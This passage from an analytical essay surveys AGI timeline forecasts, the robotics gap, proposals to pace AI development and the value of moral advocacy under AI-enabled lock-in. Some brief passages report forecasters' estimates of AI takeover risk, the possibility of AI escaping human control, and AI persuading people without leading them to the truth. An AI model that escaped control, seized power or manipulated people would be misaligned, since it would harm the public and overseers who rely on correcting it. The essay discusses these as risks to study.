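Binder also considers that machines might be unable to do some of the work. As with research, if people had to do only one task in 20 and all moved to those tasks, production could still grow 20-fold, which is more than a century of ordinary growth would bring. That growth depends on people being able and willing to do the remaining work where the factories need them.

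The delay would be longer if robots lagged far behind other AI. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many physical skills are harder for computers than the reasoning that people find difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years but all physical work only after 92 years. A gap of 80 years would rule out the industrial explosion within two decades of AGI.

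The example's 80-year gap assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by about 20% a year. If computing power instead grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chip capacity, the gap would be about 13.5 years. If physical work also needed only a thousand times as much computing as cognitive work, the gap would be less than six years.

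Binder doubts that there would be much of a gap. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and could therefore operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery, so suitable hardware has long existed. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are still far from being able to run a mine or build a power station.

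If the gap were six years and electricity then grew as Binder's model suggests, a century of growth in electricity generation would take about 13 years from the arrival of AGI. With a gap of 13 and a half years, the same growth would take a little over 20 years.

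## The dates that forecasters give

Those 13 or 20 years would begin when AGI arrives, which forecasters put anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Their dates differ partly because they disagree and partly because they are predicting different milestones. A company might have AI that writes all its code years before it has AI that can do all its research. AI that can do every expert's job might take longer still, and the technology that such AI invents would come after that.

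The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts these milestones separately. It defines an "automated coder" as AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", which the group treats as AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

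### The AI Futures Project's first forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over coding and then research at a fictional company, leading to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The scenario is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less considers 2027 the most likely year, but still thinks AGI will probably come in some other year. Several newspapers later compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians, which made its forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. The group complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines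 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The same article gives both men's earlier medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. During 2025 he postponed it to 2030, because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by November, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model.

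### The updates of April and August 2026

In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their median dates for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

They relied mainly on METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. On a steady trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His opinion of one model therefore accounts for roughly a third of the change in his date.

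By August the group had two more methods, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so

months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

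*U₀* is the present uplift, *U₁* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated these at 2, 20 and 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. With his other estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would give 33 months, and a doubling time of 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, would give 15 months.

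Using the full model, Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. His median for an automated coder was now November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

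### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled changed these forecasts more than any other evidence. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Five days after METR's assessment, all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

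They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. In August, they had estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, with AI's contribution to research speed among the measures that lagged most. A change that large in three months probably reflects new information about Anthropic as well as faster progress.

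Most of the new dates come from extending recent trends:

- If research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, keeps improving at its recent pace, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI can handle point to late 2027.
- The growing gain in research speed from each extra point on a capability index gives July or December 2027.
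- The uplift that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.

The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if the software loop can accelerate without more chips. On that timeline, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

For their remaining method, the forecasters ran many simulations of their own model with different assumptions and kept those in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched METR's estimate. Half of the simulations they kept had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the simulations that meet this requirement.

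In the unfiltered model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. The February date therefore comes from a small, unusual subset of the simulations. The model may be wrong about how AI speeds up research, in which case those simulations could match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Or METR's figure may be too high, so the filter would select the wrong simulations. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

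The methods also agree partly because most of them rely on the same evidence, either METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error about Anthropic would affect several dates. The chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also depends on the assumption that automated AI research would quickly produce expertise in other fields, which Tadepalli disputes.

### Other forecasts after METR's assessment

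Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was most of a decade away or more. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is almost exactly the AI Futures Project's definition of top-expert-dominating AI.

Paul Christiano has changed his mind too. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than 1%. He had called a takeover a high risk within three years in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a week before the interview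 appeared. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace.

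Ege Erdil, who produced many of the estimates of the returns ratio and now works at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that the software loop would bring an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips and data.

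Forecasters can also bring the arrival date forward without expecting a much faster transition afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He thinks a doubling of progress, achieved mostly with more research labour, rules out the strictest views about computing power as a bottleneck, though shortages could still slow progress later. His argument is weaker if Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew faster than before.

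By April 2025, well before METR's assessment, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI", by which Amodei means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, will arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the company credit for making a prediction but says it is unlikely to come true.

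### What larger surveys find

Panels of experts still give much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

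The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Counting the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century would move the experts' median to roughly 2057. Their answers imply about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039.

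Differences in definition can't explain most of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's. Outperforming 90% of professionals is easier than matching top experts, though the limit on cost and the need for the panel to agree might add delay. The survey also predates METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results, so the panel might answer differently now.

The most recent large survey of AI researchers is older still, from 2023. Grace and colleagues found a median forecast of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median forecast was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)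 compares the survey with prediction markets and with models based on trends in computing power, and finds that the markets and the models both put AGI in the 2030s.

Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the researchers at AI companies did. People who expect rapid progress may choose to work at AI companies, and academics see less of what the companies are building.

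Economists expect much less change even if AI advances quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked them to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks and that automated researchers could finish years of work in months or days. Under that assumption, the economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with a median forecast of 2.5% without it. At 3.5% a year, the sevenfold growth of a normal century would take about 57 years.

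Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. So even if METR's findings persuaded every economist that AGI was close, most of the disagreement about the transition after it would remain.

The table groups the forecasts by milestone.

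| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (80% range January 2027 to April 2030) | Trends in uplift, time horizon and revenue |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 (80% range June 2027 to October 2070) | Same trends, with adjustments |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Trends and filtered model |
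| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and filtered model |
| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Judgement |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Survey |
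| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | Survey |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | Survey |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Judgement |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a 1/3 chance within a year | Judgement |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | A century of new technology | Under ten years from AI's parity with human research, itself likely within two decades | Growth model |

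### How past forecasts have done

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. His first date once looked very early, but it is now later than the AI Futures Project's. But people made many other predictions in those decades, and the ones that still look plausible are the easiest to remember.

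The record of recent short-range forecasts is better evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd found that he had too. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

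The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same pattern. In spring 2026, its experts expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In the panel's earlier forecasts, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so twice in autumn 2026, with Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. If the experts had considered each year equally likely, their forecast would have implied less than a 10% chance by the end of 2026.

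These errors are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panels do, but they don't show how much earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks miss much of what matters. Such a forecaster could underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive.

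### What the revisions show

Frequent changes to a forecast aren't a sign of a bad forecaster. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. By that standard, Kokotajlo's small revisions in both directions since 2022 look better than his earlier ones, which moved his median 43 years in the same direction. The AI researchers' median fell 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which also suggests that they had been slow to notice earlier progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI rarely give specific dates or update them, so nobody can see how often they change their minds.

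The size of the revisions shows that the exact year means little. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026, and one assessment of one company then changed the whole group's forecast. Lifland's 80% range in August was 43 years wide, so a shift of two or three years in his median is small by comparison.

Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift than the data suggested, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon, because expecting it soon draws people to the field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that five kinds of expert had all shortened their estimates in recent years but that none looked especially reliable.

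### If nobody slows down

Many of the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of its forecasters assumed this and others may not have, so its older and newer dates aren't strictly comparable. Christiano's one-in-three chance is subject to a similar condition.

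The condition makes a modest difference if forecasters at the Swift Centre are right. They gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar calculates that the panel's estimates would make the AI Futures Project's median date seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AGI is near or far. If AGI is near, alarming progress might make governments more willing to act, but they would also have less time to do so.

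Several proposals to slow AI development appeared in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

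Amodei opposes a general pause, but in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Even if the rest of the work took no time, such a wait would allow at most four to six large steps a year, though companies might get round the rule with many small ones. Forty to sixty large steps would still fit into a decade, so the wait alone wouldn't prevent a century of progress in that time.

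## Whether a fast transition makes promoting better values worth more or less

Some people who want to improve the distant future think the best way is to change what people value, so that whoever holds power later uses it well. Moral attitudes usually take decades to change, so a fast transition could arrive before this work has achieved much. But it could also make whatever the work had achieved by then last for thousands of years.

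### What the work involves

Moral advocacy, also called values spreading, is the attempt to change what people care about. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann also counts indirect methods, such as good research that shows what a set of values leads to in practice. The values he has in mind include general altruism, concern for all beings that can suffer, and particular views in moral philosophy.

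Moral circle expansion means widening the circle of beings whose interests count. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute to study it, argued in 2018 that it should take priority over the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend. He expected powerful beings to go on using weaker ones for labour, experiments and entertainment. He thought future people might care about elephants and chimpanzees but not about small or strange minds, such as a conscious program that runs an asteroid mine. He therefore put the expected value of the far future close to zero, which meant that helping humanity survive would achieve little unless its values also improved.

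Promoting better values takes a long time because advocates have to win over supporters and then institutions before they can change laws. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, 46 years after the campaign began.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill presents evidence that slavery might have lasted much longer, perhaps until today, without the abolitionists. According to 80,000 Hours' *Promoting positive values*, he argues that changes in values may depend heavily on chance and may then last for thousands of years. The organisation says it is unsure whether this is right.

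Another view is that slavery ended because industry made it unprofitable. If technology drives changes in values, a century of new technology would change them a great deal with or without advocates. Cheap meat substitutes, for example, might end most factory farming before most people had changed their minds about animals. But people who had never changed their minds might not object to mistreating digital minds. Baumann thinks that values and technology probably influence each other, since concern for animals is one reason people develop meat substitutes.

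### Why the work might come too late

If a transition had interrupted the British campaign against the slave trade after ten years, in 1797, the trade would still have been legal. AI could give today's advocates better research and arguments, but their audience would still think at human speed. Attitudes also change as younger generations replace older ones, and AI can't speed that up.

How far a campaign for better values gets before the most important decisions are made depends on both when AGI arrives and how long the transition takes. Suppose a campaign needs 40 years and AGI arrives after ten. If AGI's owners settle the most important questions immediately, the campaign will be a quarter done. If the transition takes 20 years and those decisions come at the end, it will be three-quarters done.

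Public opinion might also matter less. It influences governments partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. AI that could do all the work and fighting would weaken that influence. The people who train and control the most powerful systems would then have much more say, and a campaign could persuade millions of people without reaching anyone who trains or controls those systems. If AI escaped human control, the public's values might not matter at all. Baumann lists this possibility among the ways moral advocacy could be futile.

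He suggests influencing the values of the people who shape the technology. Ten years might be long enough, because there are so few of them. Moral advocacy can also recruit people who go on to work on AI, in which case it could help even if the public's values later reverted. But someone recruited a year before AGI would have little time to contribute.

Targeting a small group raises a moral problem. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that a small part of humanity should not directly decide how the future goes, even if AGI developers are forced into drastic action. It opposes locking in the moral opinions of any company, government or nation, or even of humanity today. If developers followed this advice, their moral opinions would have less effect on the future, and so would a campaign to change them.

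### How values could last

Values have changed throughout history partly because nobody could stop them from changing. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Forethought, October 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to prevent such change. The result would be lock-in, where some values or institutions persist for a very long time because those in power can prevent them from changing. The table shows how this would work.

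| Why values and institutions have changed | How AGI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Records decay, or people alter them | Exact digital copies in many places, which computers compare and repair |
| Leaders die and their successors want something else | AI systems that don't age, with fresh copies to replace any that change |
| Later generations reinterpret the founders' goals | An early copy, restarted whenever there is doubt about what the goals require |
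| Officials, police or soldiers refuse to obey | AI systems that do their jobs |
| Rivals win a war or a revolution | AI-run armed forces and an economy that no rival can match |

Comparing copies is a powerful way to remove errors. Suppose that each of three copies has a 1% chance of developing the same error in a given year, and that the errors occur independently. The error wins a majority vote only if at least two copies develop it in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must develop it, and the probability is about 0.001%. But comparing copies only preserves the original goals, including any mistake the designers made when they specified them.

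No one can write a constitution that covers every future question, which is why the restarted copies matter. An AI that understood what the founders wanted could judge new cases. Because each consultation would begin with the same stored copy, the AI's opinions wouldn't drift over the centuries.

Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They assume that developers can reliably give AI the goals they choose, and that no rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution, perhaps because most major powers agreed to set it up. They argue that this would be technically feasible, but people might still choose a system that lets later generations change its goals, as most constitutions do.

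Holden Karnofsky had earlier identified lock-in as a weakness in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was supported by some informal notes by Riedel but no detailed technical report. The 2022 paper supplied much of the missing analysis, but nobody has built an institution like the one it describes, and the longest-lived human institutions are only a few thousand years old.

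MacAskill's 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that early choices could have very long-lasting effects in other ways too. People who no longer died of old age could keep their power indefinitely. Those who designed new kinds of minds could decide what those minds would want. The first settlers of other star systems might hold them against anyone who came later. And once civilisation had discovered most possible technology, fewer inventions would upset the existing order. A century of progress in a decade would make all of these happen sooner.

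### Tomasik's case for spreading values

Brian Tomasik compares advocacy with preventing human extinction in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. His example is a person who wants the future to contain as much happiness as possible and would fill the universe with matter arranged to produce it. Few people share that aim. For someone who holds it, the value of the future is roughly

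P × U/N

where *P* is the probability that humanity survives and settles space, *N* is the number of people competing to shape the future, and *U* is the number of them who share the aim.

Preventing extinction raises *P*, and advocacy raises *U*. Because the two are multiplied, the better choice is the one that produces the larger percentage increase. Tomasik thinks that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of supporters of a rare view by 1% to 10%. Advocacy loses this advantage when the view is common. If 50 million of 500 million people already agreed, winning 50,000 more would also be an increase of only 0.1%.

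The formula treats every other future as worthless. If those futures are worth a fraction *E* of the best one, the value of work on extinction relative to advocacy is

(X/Y) × (1 + E/(U/N))

where *X* and *Y* are the percentage changes that each kind of work achieves. If one person in 100,000 shares the aim and *E* is one in 10,000, the bracket equals 11. Advocacy then has to achieve more than 11 times the percentage change to be the better choice. Tomasik thinks it easily could, because a group that small could grow quickly.

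A fast transition would have two opposing effects. It would leave less time for advocacy, making *Y* smaller. But if power over the future became concentrated, *N* would also be smaller. If a thousand people were deciding and ten of them already agreed, persuading one more would raise *U* by 10%, although that person would probably be much harder to reach than a member of the public.

*U* counts supporters in the far future, so the argument holds only if the change also lasts. Tomasik thinks that most values will very likely be lost through chance or competition. His case depends on the possibility that within a few centuries someone will build a system that preserves its goals indefinitely, or that distant regions of space will each keep their own values.

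Anthis also relied on lock-in to answer the common objection that AI safety is urgent and values can wait. He argued that values are just as urgent if an intelligence explosion may fix them in place, or if spacecraft leave too fast for later moral views to reach them. He conceded that without lock-in, later generations could more easily undo what advocates had achieved. He also guessed that technical research was somewhat easier than changing society, and considered this the strongest argument against his position.

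### Christiano's objections

In *Against moral advocacy*, a reply to Tomasik, Paul Christiano (2013) says that changing society's long-term values seems far-fetched, but his main objection is that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Showing that lock-in would make the change last therefore doesn't answer that objection.

His best-known argument is that groups with different values waste resources competing for influence when they could use those resources to make the future better for everyone. In an example with invented payoffs, two groups each start with half the influence over the future.

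| | Other group improves the future | Other group campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **Your group improves the future** | 60 for you, 60 for them | 44 for you, 66 for them |
| **Your group campaigns** | 66 for you, 44 for them | 50 for you, 50 for them |

Each group does better by campaigning, whatever the other does. But if both campaign, each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

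The forum post *Considerations for growing the pie* collects arguments of this kind, several of them in Christiano's words. One is that people may have reason to cooperate even without any realistic hope that the other side will return the favour. The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the prisoner's partner is a perfect copy made a moment ago. The copy will reason the same way and almost certainly make the same choice, so cooperating is the better option. Groups that think alike may be in a similar position, though how alike they have to be is a difficult question in decision theory.

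Baumann replies that this applies poorly to the values he wants to spread, because opposing campaigns cancel out only if their aims conflict, and hardly anyone wants less compassion. Anthis similarly reported that no one he talked to had ever told him they liked keeping their moral circle small. Baumann adds that democracies already handle differences in values by letting each group campaign and then making the groups compromise in parliament, which is wasteful but works fairly well.

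Their reply is less convincing when extending moral concern to more beings would require people to give something up. If concern for digital minds ruled out most profitable uses of AI, the owners of AI companies would have a reason to campaign against it.

Lock-in makes the dilemma worse. Groups that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a rival that breaks an agreement, which gives everyone a reason to cooperate. If one decade settled who would have influence over the next ten thousand years, nobody could retaliate later, so each group would be more tempted to take what it could. They would also all lose more if the struggle led to war or hasty decisions about AI.

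Christiano also makes the practical argument that altruists depend on other people's goodwill for funding, permission and help. He would rather work on something most people think is good than try to "distort the values of the future at their expense". A campaign to influence the few people who control AI could quickly lose that goodwill if the public found out.

His remaining argument is moral. If other people still disagreed with him after careful reflection, he would want to give some weight to their preferences. On this view, a future run by people with different considered values still has some value, so changing their values gains less than Tomasik's formula implies.

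*Considerations for growing the pie* adds that advocates may be wrong. This matters more if the result is permanent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the values someone promotes would do as much harm as the right ones would do good. The expected benefit is then only 40% of what it would be if they were certain to be right. The post accepts that spending some resources to secure a fair share of influence may be right, if only to avoid rewarding people who try to take everything.

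Tomasik came to agree with much of this. He now begins his essay with a note that he disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. He still defends offering people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about, which he thinks they should welcome. He and Baumann find advocacy that only promotes one side the hardest to defend.

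Christiano did think some effects of the transition could last. In a summary of another post on his blog, Rational Altruist, he wrote that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the present. He thought there was a good chance that AI would change this, so that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI could have very long-lasting consequences. So his case against advocacy doesn't depend on denying that lock-in could happen.

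### Whether people would reach the same values anyway

If everyone would arrive at much the same values after enough thought, persuading them early would achieve little. AI might help people reach those values sooner by explaining the best arguments on each side of a moral question, finding inconsistencies in a person's views and describing how life would go under different policies.

The historical evidence for convergence is disputed. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that the spread of liberal values over the centuries suggests that people are discovering moral truths. In the Slate Star Codex dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), one speaker cites free speech, decolonisation and the end of slavery as changes in the same direction. Another replies that Western countries had spent the previous five hundred years colonising other places, so someone making Huemer's argument in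 1750 could have concluded that colonialism was a moral truth.

Tomasik gives a reason to expect people's values to converge less than their beliefs about facts. Organisms that misunderstand the world tend to die out, so competition favours intelligence and accurate beliefs. He sees no similar pressure towards the values he cares about. Values might converge for other reasons, such as the advantages of cooperation and of rules that different groups can all accept. But these advantages favour rules that benefit groups with bargaining power, and most beings outside today's moral circle have none.

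In their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence could produce an excellent future by itself only if most people reached the right moral views and were motivated to act on them. They think this is unlikely. Someone can accept that an action is right and still not want to do it. And if there are no moral facts independent of what people think, reflection could lead people with different starting points to different conclusions.

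MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose one group cares mainly about life on Earth and another wants to create as many happy beings as possible across the galaxy. If the first group got Earth and the second got most of the distant stars, both would have nearly everything they want. A few people with the right values might then achieve a great deal without persuading anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that compromise could fail if a small group took all the power, since it would have no need to trade, or if groups threatened to harm what others value.

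Advocacy can still help if compromise works, because the bargain will include a group of beings' interests only if someone cares about them. Baumann similarly argues that a little concern can do a lot of good. Societies that care only slightly about farm animals still pass basic welfare laws and require stunning before slaughter, which he thinks prevents a large part of the suffering. A campaign that had won over only a small minority by the time of the transition might therefore already have achieved much of its benefit.

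AI could also make people's reflection worse. Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting people from manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. A very persuasive AI could get people to agree without leading them to the truth. Dai lists several such problems, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, and thinks at least one of them probably can't be reduced to an acceptable risk without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

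Even if people would all agree after a century of reflection, lock-in after ten years would leave them with the views they held in year ten. This is a reason to promote careful reflection and institutions that can revise their positions, since both would help whichever moral views turn out to be right. *Considerations for growing the pie* counts such work as making the future better for everyone, so Christiano's objection to competing for influence wouldn't apply.

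### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A campaign's effect grows steadily over 40 years, so it has reached a quarter of its full size when the transition comes in year 10. One unit is the value of the full effect for one year.

| What happens | Effect achieved | How long it lasts | Value in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transition or lock-in during the campaign | All | 100 years on average | 100 |
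| Transition in year 10 without lock-in | A quarter | 100 years on average | 25 |
| Transition in year 10 with lock-in | A quarter | 10,000 years | 2,500 |

Without lock-in, the transition cuts the value of the campaign to a quarter. With it, the unfinished campaign is worth 25 times as much as the finished one would have been. But this assumes that people wouldn't have reached the same values anyway and that the people the campaign persuaded keep their influence. Allowing for both gives

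value with lock-in = 2,500 × c × s

where *c* is the chance that values would not have converged anyway, and *s* is the share of their ordinary influence that the persuaded people still hold when the lock-in happens. The campaign is worth more than the original 100 units only if *c* × *s* is above 4%.

| Chance of no convergence (*c*) | Share of influence kept (*s*) | Value in units |
|---|---|---|
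| 80% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 250 |
| 20% | 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 5% | about 63 |
| 10% | 10% | 25 |

A low value of *s* is easy to imagine. If the campaign has persuaded 10% of the public but only 1% of the people who control AI, and those people make all the decisions, *s* is 10% and the campaign needs *c* to be above 40%. The two factors may also be linked, since a small group that ignores the public might hear fewer objections to its views and so be less likely to converge with everyone else.

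Lock-in might not happen. In the second row, with *c* at 50% and *s* at 20%, the campaign is worth 250 units if lock-in happens. Without lock-in, the quarter effect would last 100 years, and the campaign, with a fifth of the influence, would be worth 5 units. Lock-in must therefore be at least 39% likely for the campaign's expected value to reach 100 units.

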